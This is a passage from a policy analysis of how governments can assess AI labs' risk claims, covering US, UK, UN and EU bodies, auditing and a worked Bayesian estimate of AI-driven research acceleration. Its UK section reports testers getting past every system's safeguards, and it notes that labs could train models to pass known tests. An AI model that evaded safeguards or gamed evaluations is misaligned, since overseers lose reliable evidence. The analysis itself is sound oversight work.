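In March, Trump appointed the first 13 members of the council that will write the risk report (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies, and only one, the physicist John Martinis, worked at a university. In Trump's first term, by contrast, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives.

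At least eight of the 13 have a large financial interest in AI. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sell the chips that models run on, and Michael Dell sells servers. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz are senior figures at Oracle, which rents out computing power.

The best argument for choosing such people is that they know things outsiders do not. Huang knows how many advanced chips his company expects to sell, which helps forecast how fast AI will improve. Zuckerberg can ask his staff for test results that no critic has seen. Executives can also tell the council which precautions their companies could adopt quickly and which would take years. Labs may cooperate more readily with a report by people they respect, and a president who trusts the members is more likely to read it.

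But executives can also withhold inconvenient results, and few run tests themselves. On earlier councils, industry members were usually chief technology officers or heads of research, who could better explain how a test worked. Nobody on the March list works mainly on AI risk or biosecurity, although biosecurity is one of the report's three subjects. The list includes leading figures from Meta and Google but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, so some members may have to judge their competitors' models.

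A warning from this council deserves more weight than a reassurance, because most of its members profit when the industry grows. A warning that applied only to competitors' products would be an exception. If members recommended precautions that would slow their own companies, that would be good evidence that they took the danger seriously.

The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said in March that it would appoint more. If all 11 remaining seats went to people with no stake in AI, the eight members with large interests would make up a third of the council. The council could also hear its executives as witnesses and leave the drafting to others. It would then keep most of the executives' knowledge while reducing their influence over the conclusion. The 1972 law on advisory committees gives outsiders some right to see how the council works.

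### CAISSI, the US testing centre

The Commerce Department has a small centre that tests AI models. It recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily submitted models to it since 2024, and many other leading labs joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida.

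*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

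The White House is also becoming more involved in running the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who also co-chairs the science council, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. These details come from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story by The Information. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to one of its offices informally.

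Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since an agency can gain influence by telling its superiors what they want to hear.

None of these accounts includes an example of an official softening a finding. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can't notice a softened finding when the centre publishes nothing. If the centre published even a short summary of each test on completion, outsiders could detect a later change by the White House much more easily. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is some evidence that labs find its work useful, but OpenAI might also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator with the power to block a release.

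### The unpublished US framework

An executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review the most capable models before release. The order ruled out any reading that would create a licensing system. According to the legal site Just Security, the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create one.

The administration finalised the framework around the start of August but did not release it, and CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the text and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. The two sides reached an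 agreement about documents in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came in a letter of October 30, with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages:

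- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and would reveal confidential business information and legal advice. It also said it could not separate out any part of the records for release.

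Some secrecy is reasonable, because a lab that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But these reasons apply much less to the framework's legal basis, or to a general description of what a lab has to submit and who decides. Without that description, critics can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every lab.

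The government drew up the list of trusted partners from labs' confidential customer lists. A lab's customers can be good judges of whether a model helps them defend their computers, but they are not a substitute for critics, because they chose to buy the lab's products and may want early access to the next one.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public use. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

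The think tank often criticizes Trump, but this sequence of events supports its argument fairly well. OpenAI's chief executive called the limited launch "bad news", so the company apparently did not want it. OpenAI may have feared the treatment Anthropic had received, or it may have valued good relations with a large customer. Either way, labs now have a strong reason to cooperate with government testers, who get better access than they would under a purely voluntary system. Labs also have a reason to tell officials whatever will get their models released.

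*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that technology companies and AI policy groups were both worried about the secrecy, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. Labs and their critics often disagree about how strict rules should be, so their agreement that the government should explain its rules deserves some weight.

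In late September, heads of AI companies also signed an accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding" and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define their own oversight. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. A lab's statement that it has kept such a promise is therefore very weak evidence for an assessor, unless the lab also supplies records that someone can check.

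### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's testers have more money and a steadier record of publishing. The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in its science department in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has hired experienced staff from AI labs, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know where to look for problems, but they may share some of their former colleagues' assumptions.

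Labs have no legal duty to give the institute access. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, several agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release, but *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most had not yet done so. Access had improved by late 2024, when the institute and its US counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published reports on both.

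OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that they had given the institute access that ordinary users don't get, including to early versions of safeguards and models with some protections removed. This access makes a test much more informative. If a finished product refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, testers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter has blocked the answer. If the model still gives useless advice without the filter, the danger is lower, even if somebody later finds a way past the filter.

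The UK government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding. A lab that disliked the institute's findings could therefore give it less access next time. CAISSI faces the same pressure towards capture, although the institute's larger budget helps it do research that does not depend on any one lab.

The institute is not a regulator and leaves decisions about release to the labs. It said in 2024 that it would publish only some of its results, withholding details that were commercially sensitive or could threaten national security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is an example of this partial disclosure. The institute's testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. For one kind of biological misuse, this took them about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another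 released six months later.

This is useful evidence that labs can improve their safeguards, but the institute did not name the two models. Readers could not use the comparison to judge whether a particular lab's assurances were true, and a lab with weak safeguards avoided embarrassment. The institute cannot demand access, so agreeing to anonymity in return for it may be reasonable, but a government that could demand access would have less reason to agree.

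### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has one of the clearest procedures of any current assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs a group of more than 100 independent experts and has the final say over the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that advises the group. AI companies and civil society groups can comment on drafts but do not decide what goes in. The report explains disagreements among experts and makes no policy recommendations.

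Like the earthquake procedure, these rules let interested parties supply evidence and criticism without controlling the conclusion. They also make it harder for a government to remove a finding it dislikes. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line, which makes the result harder for them to disown but also lets them weaken it. A government can ignore Bengio's report more easily because it never had to approve the wording.

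When one person has the final say over a report, that person's strong views can shape it. Bengio has often warned that AI could cause human extinction, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI. Like many other expert witnesses, he therefore has a cause and an organisation to protect. The panel and the outside reviewers can object to his choices, and anyone can look up the research the report cites. Readers could judge his influence better if the group also published its reviewers' comments and the writers' replies.

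The larger weakness is that the experts have no power to obtain private evidence. They rely on published research, some of it by labs, and a lab that comments on a draft can choose which unpublished facts to mention. An annual report also goes out of date quickly, so the group published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 on developments since its first full report. An assessor could use the full report for subjects that change slowly and check its claims about the newest models against more recent tests.

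The report's treatment of disagreement is a good defence against false balance, because writers who explain why experts disagree can also say where the evidence is strong and where it is thin. A panel that only recorded votes would help readers less, as happened with the lone dissent in Europe's glyphosate review.

### The UN and EU scientific panels

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The secretary-general recommended them after an open call, and the assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States cast one of the two votes against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

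The panel's main job is to write an annual summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the rules do not bar everyone who has one. The panel can therefore include people who work for AI companies, whose knowledge it may need. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from filling many seats, but employees of several companies could still fill many between them.

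The coin-jar experiments showed that disclosure may not be enough to correct for bias. Unlike the advisers in those experiments, panel members must defend their views to colleagues who know the subject. The panel could use this advantage by having a member without a stake write the first draft on any question that affects another member's employer.

The European Union took a stricter approach to conflicts of interest. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish declarations of their interests. The independence requirement protects the panel from the most obvious form of capture, but it excludes all current lab staff. Academics who receive research funding from a lab are a harder case, since they may depend on its goodwill without working for it.

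Unlike the UN panel and Bengio's group, the EU panel also has a way to obtain private evidence. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can alert the European Commission's AI Office. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from the company. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. From August 2, 2026, it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, on a company that refuses.

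The Commission decides whether to use these powers, so political pressure can still affect the response to an alert even though the panel is independent of companies. A commissioner who feared a trade dispute with the United States might decline to act on an alert. Publishing the number of alerts, and the Commission's reasons for acting or not, would make such a decision harder to hide.

### Comparing the bodies

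| Body | Who sits | Who supplies evidence | Who can check it | How it records dissent | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Senior US officials | Labs, agencies and other groups | Agencies with their own powers | No known rule | Announcements so far |
| US science council | Mostly technology executives | Members and people they consult | Outsiders, if the council releases its evidence | No known rule | Risk report in preparation |
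| CAISSI | US government testers | Labs, voluntarily | Its own testers | No known rule | No recent test reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government researchers | Labs, voluntarily | Its own testers | No known rule | Selected results |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with a panel nominated by countries | Published research and reviewers | Any reader, for cited work | In the text | Full report and updates |
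| UN panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Existing research | Any reader, for public work | No rule in its founding resolution | Annual report |
| EU panel | Up to 60 experts independent of AI companies | Research, and companies through the Commission | The Commission, with legal powers | No rule in the AI Act | Members' interests |

No body on this list combines full access to private evidence, independence from both labs and ministers, and a duty to publish. The EU has the strongest legal powers, the UK institute has more experience of testing unreleased models, and Bengio's group handles disagreement most openly. A small country assessing a model could start with the international report, ask the UK institute about that model, and pass any unanswered questions to the Commission if the company sells in the EU.

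A government would have to check that the bodies were not all repeating the same evidence. If a lab described a test to the UK institute and published a summary, and the international report and the UN panel's report then both included that summary, four documents would rest on one test. The daily intelligence briefings before the Iraq war similarly repeated the same evidence, which made it look better corroborated than it was.

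The gaps in the table under dissent are easier to fill than those under access. CAISSI or the UK institute could let a tester who disagreed with a conclusion attach a signed or anonymous note explaining why. This would cost almost nothing and require no new law. The note would also give an outside reviewer a place to start, as the Energy Department's objection about aluminium tubes should have done in 2002.

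### Employees as witnesses

Lab employees can tell an assessor about tests their employer has not disclosed, but they may lose their jobs for doing so. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

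The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

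OpenAI faces scrutiny over safety and the researchers have reputations to defend, so both have reasons to describe events in their own favour. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it more harshly against people who embarrass it. An investigator would need the messages to METR, the company's policy, and a record of how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it to find out whether that happened here.

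Whichever account is right, the dismissals could reduce the evidence available, because other employees may decide that talking to evaluators is dangerous. An assessor should then find silence less reassuring. In the earlier example of a risk test scored from 1 to 5, an assessor who heard nothing would estimate the risk at 3.25 if insiders revealed half of the bad scores the lab was hiding. If fear cut that share to a quarter, the estimate should rise to about 3.35. The change is small because the lab may not have run the test.

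Legal protection for such witnesses depends on where they work, what they disclose and whom they tell. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage serious safety incidents at the developers of the most capable models. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken.

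Another California law protects employees who testify before a public body, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe their information reveals a violation of the law. Much of what worries people about AI is legal, so this law would help an employee who reported a false safety statement more than one who thought a lawful project was reckless. METR is a private nonprofit, so neither law clearly covers a disclosure to it. Whether either law could help the three researchers would depend on what they disclosed and to whom.

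The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also bars listed companies from retaliating against an employee who gives Congress information that the employee reasonably believes shows fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when its shares began trading in November. The act could cover someone who testified that the company had misled investors about a safety test, but not someone who testified only that its plans were dangerous. In 2025, senators proposed a federal AI whistleblower law that would have covered a wider range of dangers.

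The EU's AI Act extends the union's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In Britain, an 1892 law makes it a crime to punish a witness for evidence given to a parliamentary committee, unless the witness gave it in bad faith. This protection also covers testimony about lawful risks, so a parliamentary hearing is a relatively safe place for an engineer to describe them.

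Even a strong law mostly compensates employees after the harm is done. An employee who wins a case two years later may have lost valuable shares, and other labs may be reluctant to hire them. Assessors can reduce the risk by taking evidence in confidence, but the case of Curveball showed that they cannot rely on confidential testimony alone. An employee might instead tell the assessor which test to ask about and when the lab ran it. The assessor could then request the records of every test from that month, so that the lab would not learn who had spoken. The assessor's conclusion would then depend on the records instead of the witness's word.

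## A procedure for weighing the claims, worked through on one dispute

A government could combine the most promising methods into one procedure with seven steps. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, so the case for it depends on the evidence for each step, which is much stronger for some steps than others.

### The seven steps

| Step | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A body with no stake in the answer writes narrow questions | Panels on missile threats and surveys on AI catastrophe disagreed partly because they had asked different questions | Strong on exact wording, weak on who should write it |
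| Witnesses declare their interests, funding and access to evidence | Assessors need these facts to estimate likelihood ratios, but disclosure alone backfired in the coin-jar experiment | Weak |
| People with access to the data check the claims, and critics' nominees get the same access | A 50% chance of a check made listeners 23 points more likely to be right, and an unchecked witness misled US agencies about Iraq | Strong |
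| Proponents argue, and separate evaluators judge | Hearing experts exchange reasons helped listeners, and US nuclear regulators recommend separate roles | Moderate |
| Evaluators give private probabilities, and an official combines them | Correcting and averaging British analysts' answers cut their error by 61%, though much of the gain came from toning down extreme answers | Moderate |
| The assessor publishes sincere dissent with reasons | Groups with real disagreement searched for evidence more fairly, but quoting dissenters can exaggerate their support | Moderate |
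| The assessor scores forecasts later | Scoring rewards honest probabilities, but only once the outcome is known | Strong for the next year or two, weak beyond that |

A national academy or a public audit office could write the questions, provided it takes no money from labs or campaign groups. Each question should name a measure, a threshold and a date. Both sides should see a draft, because they will probably notice loaded wording sooner than a neutral official would.

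Most of the budget should go to checking the claims. In theory, opposing parties reveal the truth only if someone who wants a fact known can prove it, and a critic who cannot see a lab's data can prove very little. Critics should therefore be able to nominate a few technically competent people who see everything the assessor's staff see, under the same confidentiality rules. This would also make it harder for the staff to be lenient with a lab.

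Lab employees and critics then question each other in front of the evaluators, who belong to neither side. Each evaluator writes down a probability before discussing the case with colleagues, and another afterwards. An evaluator who still disagrees with the combined answer can publish a signed note explaining why.

### What auditors can check

Financial auditors examine a company's confidential records and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for the most capable AI models. Third-party auditors would verify a lab's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. They would examine the whole company, not only the models it sells, because a model can do harm while only the lab's staff are using it.

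The proposal, published in January 2026, includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit took on trust.

| Level | What auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the lab, and mainly judge a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a minimum for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the lab's statements, and look at risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced labs |
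| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the lab that would matter to the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit could catch a mistake in a lab's reasoning but might miss evidence the lab had deliberately hidden. A minister who reads that a lab has "passed an audit" should therefore ask what level of audit it was.

Most outside evaluators get even less access. According to Brundage and colleagues, at the end of 2025 most could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. They worked under confidential contracts whose terms varied from lab to lab, and labs could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published. Their reports described a model at one moment, although labs often update models without letting evaluators test them again. Few examined how a company makes decisions about safety. Labs took part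 voluntarily, so evaluators depended on the goodwill of the companies they were judging.

Financial auditing shows how such dependence can go wrong. Before the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, auditors earned much of their income from a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend a public body to oversee auditors, waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI and might gain business if governments required audits. The admission that nobody can yet provide the two highest levels is fairly credible, though, because it does not help to sell audits.

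METR has shown that an evaluator with access can disagree with a lab. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models had posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. But METR thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

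That review was part of a larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

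This was much better access than most evaluators get, but the public saw little of what it produced. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A critic's nominee with the same access could at least have told the public whether METR had interpreted the hidden evidence fairly.

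### Is AI already speeding up AI development?

Labs disagree about whether AI has begun to help researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more. The investigation concerned this dispute, which matters a great deal to governments because such a loop could improve models faster than anyone can test them.

They also measure different things. Anthropic counts how much of the work AI does, its engineers estimate how much faster they work, and METR estimates how much faster models improve. These quantities can differ widely. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms are only one cause of better models, since labs also use more computing power each year. To double the overall rate of progress, a lab might have to find better algorithms 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To find them that quickly, its researchers might have to work four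 to nine times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. On the same assumptions, researchers who worked three times as fast would improve models only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That could be true even if the company's models were improving only slightly faster.

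A useful question would therefore specify the rate at which models improve. The assessor could ask, "During 2026, did help from AI make models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind improve, on average, at least 1.5 times as fast as they would have without it?" The assessor would also have to choose a measure of improvement in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began improving faster around the time labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But one of its four measures showed no speed-up, so a party that chose the measure afterwards could pick whichever one supported its position.

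Next, each speaker declares what it might gain from either answer.

| Speaker | Possible gain from reporting a speed-up | Possible gain from reporting none |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Looks ahead of competitors, and supports its chief executive's call for labs to slow down together | Stays below a threshold in its own safety policy, and gives officials less reason to intervene |
| Google DeepMind | Persuades customers and recruits that it is keeping up | Reassures regulators, and takes the credit for its own investment |
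| OpenAI | Impresses investors, and promotes a safety measure that it proposed | Keeps its position hidden from competitors |
| METR | Gets more attention for its warnings and more demand for its work | Stays on good terms with labs that give it access |

### The evidence from each lab

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To produce this figure, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a six-level scale. None of the measured work reached the top level,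 where AI works entirely alone.

The estimate is useful because the method is explicit and Anthropic can repeat it. But Anthropic's own models did the grading, and a small change in how they distinguished "leading" from "collaborating" could change the 26% figure a lot. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above.

Anthropic's statements about speed have also differed between audiences. Its public risk report in August said that AI had significantly increased research speed, but had less than doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version added that the speed had plausibly more than doubled. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress if AI is plausibly the cause, so the company had some reason to prefer a figure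 just below 2. By early November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Google DeepMind gave a different answer in October. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the lab had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment.

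The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true. AI could help a lab release models more often without making each year's improvement larger, or it could have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. An assessor should ask Google for the index and for its estimate of what the index would have been without AI.

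On November 22, instead of an estimate, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast.

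*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the published figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI published them despite this disadvantage, which makes it more likely that it meant to inform people, though the figures also show the company making rapid progress. OpenAI chose the text for the test, so an auditor should check whether later models had trained on more code like it, which would lower the loss without making the models better at much else.

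A faster fall in loss does not prove that models are becoming more capable at the same pace. Labs train a model in two stages, and loss reflects only the first. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Two such indexes show no change in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

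The fall in loss may also have come from human research, without much help from AI. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The timing fits, because in about March OpenAI released a model that its president had described as the product of two years' research. This could explain a sudden improvement in 2026, but it would be less convincing if loss kept falling as fast through 2027.

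### The worked calculation

An evaluator can now estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer to the question were yes, and how likely it would be if the answer were no. The numbers below are illustrative, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Chance if yes | Chance if no | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes figures like those from September | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
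| Google DeepMind reports no significant speed-up, and its chief later credits AI | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's loss falls as steeply as it did | 60% | 20% | 3 |

If the evaluator starts at even odds, the odds become 1.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.25 to 1. The probability is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%.

METR's analysis of the loss record has no row of its own because it uses OpenAI's data. It helps the evaluator interpret those data and has already influenced the ratio of 3. The next table shows what happens if the evaluator mistakenly counts the analysis as separate evidence, or changes one of the other assumptions.

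| Change | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 69% |
| The evaluator counts METR's analysis as separate evidence, with another ratio of 3 | 6.75 | 87% |
| Google would deny a speed-up 72% of the time even if it had one | 4.05 | 80% |
| Anthropic would publish such figures equally often either way | 1.5 | 60% |
| Ordinary research would produce OpenAI's result 40% of the time | 1.125 | 53% |

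Counting the same data twice changes the answer by 18 points, more than misjudging either company's motives does. The explanation of OpenAI's result matters almost as much. Auditors should therefore begin by asking OpenAI which changes reduced the loss, who or what proposed them, and when. This would probably achieve more than another month of discussing Google's motives.

Counting sources would hide all this. Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's record, METR's analysis and Kavukcuoglu's remarks all seem to support the claim of a speed-up, and only Google's October report counts against it, so the claim would have the support of four of the five sources, or 80%. That count would be the same whether OpenAI's record was decisive or worthless. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) repeats Anthropic's figure, while *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating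 AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) and Brinsa's article both describe METR's investigation. Including these three would raise the count to seven of eight, or 88%, although none of them adds a new test.

### What METR's investigation adds

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that different analytical choices produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer produced 1.4.

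METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, an overall rate of 1.9 would mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is above the question's threshold of 1.5. An overall rate of 1.4 would mean that AI had made progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is below the threshold. Both answers come from the same investigation, so the assessor has to choose the comparison beforehand.

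The investigation also overlaps with Anthropic's September figures, since both draw on the company's internal records. Suppose the evaluator gives METR's findings a ratio of 2, which is fairly low because they concern only one of the three labs. If METR's findings replace Anthropic's figures, the odds are 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, a probability of 75%. If the evaluator multiplies by the ratios for both, the probability rises to 82%. The right answer is probably closer to 75%, because METR had seen the internal records and could correct for some of what Anthropic might exaggerate.

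Anthropic's acceleration also has a good rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a series of comments that began in 2024 and now covers METR's investigation, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic was late to benefit from the same training method. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and shows that the data also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

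METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of what has happened since. Its reasons are among the redacted evidence. The public evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's models are improving faster and that AI is part of the reason. That evidence is weaker on how much AI has contributed, and weaker still on whether all three labs have sped up by half.

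### Combining, dissenting and scoring

Suppose three evaluators privately give probabilities of 55%, 69% and 80%. The simple average is 68%, and averaging the log-odds gives 69%. Because the results are so close, an assessor need not spend long choosing between the methods here. The choice mattered much more for the tiny probabilities of human extinction.

The evaluator at 55% could publish a dissent based on nostalgebraist's argument, and a useful dissent would also include a prediction. Anthropic's models should keep improving at about the current rate if a new training method caused the acceleration, but the rate should keep rising if AI's help is compounding, as Cotra thinks it could be. The assessor could ask everyone for the probability that METR, using the same method and access, will estimate a rate above 2.5 in October 2027.

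A few earlier forecasts can already be scored. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's central estimate is well above that. Greenblatt often warns about AI risk, so his low forecast also shows that people worried about AI do not always overestimate its progress.

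Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An assessor should therefore agree on a replacement test before models reach the top score on the current one.

### Objections

Delay is a serious problem because a lab can release several models in the eleven weeks that METR's visit took. Brundage and colleagues say that a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each audit to state the conditions under which it stops being valid. A government could keep evaluators and access agreements in place permanently, so it would not have to arrange them for each dispute. For an urgent decision, two evaluators could answer one question in a week and label the answer provisional. They would make more mistakes than a full panel, but officials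 would otherwise have to decide with no independent check.

Labs will object that sharing secrets is dangerous. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster, which is a good reason to keep some details private if the worry is that AI is already moving too fast. But a lab that decides alone what to redact can also remove anything embarrassing. An independent official with the right clearance could rule on each redaction. The evaluators and the critics' nominees would still see everything, and could tell the public whether the hidden evidence made the conclusion stronger or weaker. If a lab refused access, a legislature could compel it. Mowshowitz, for instance, wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

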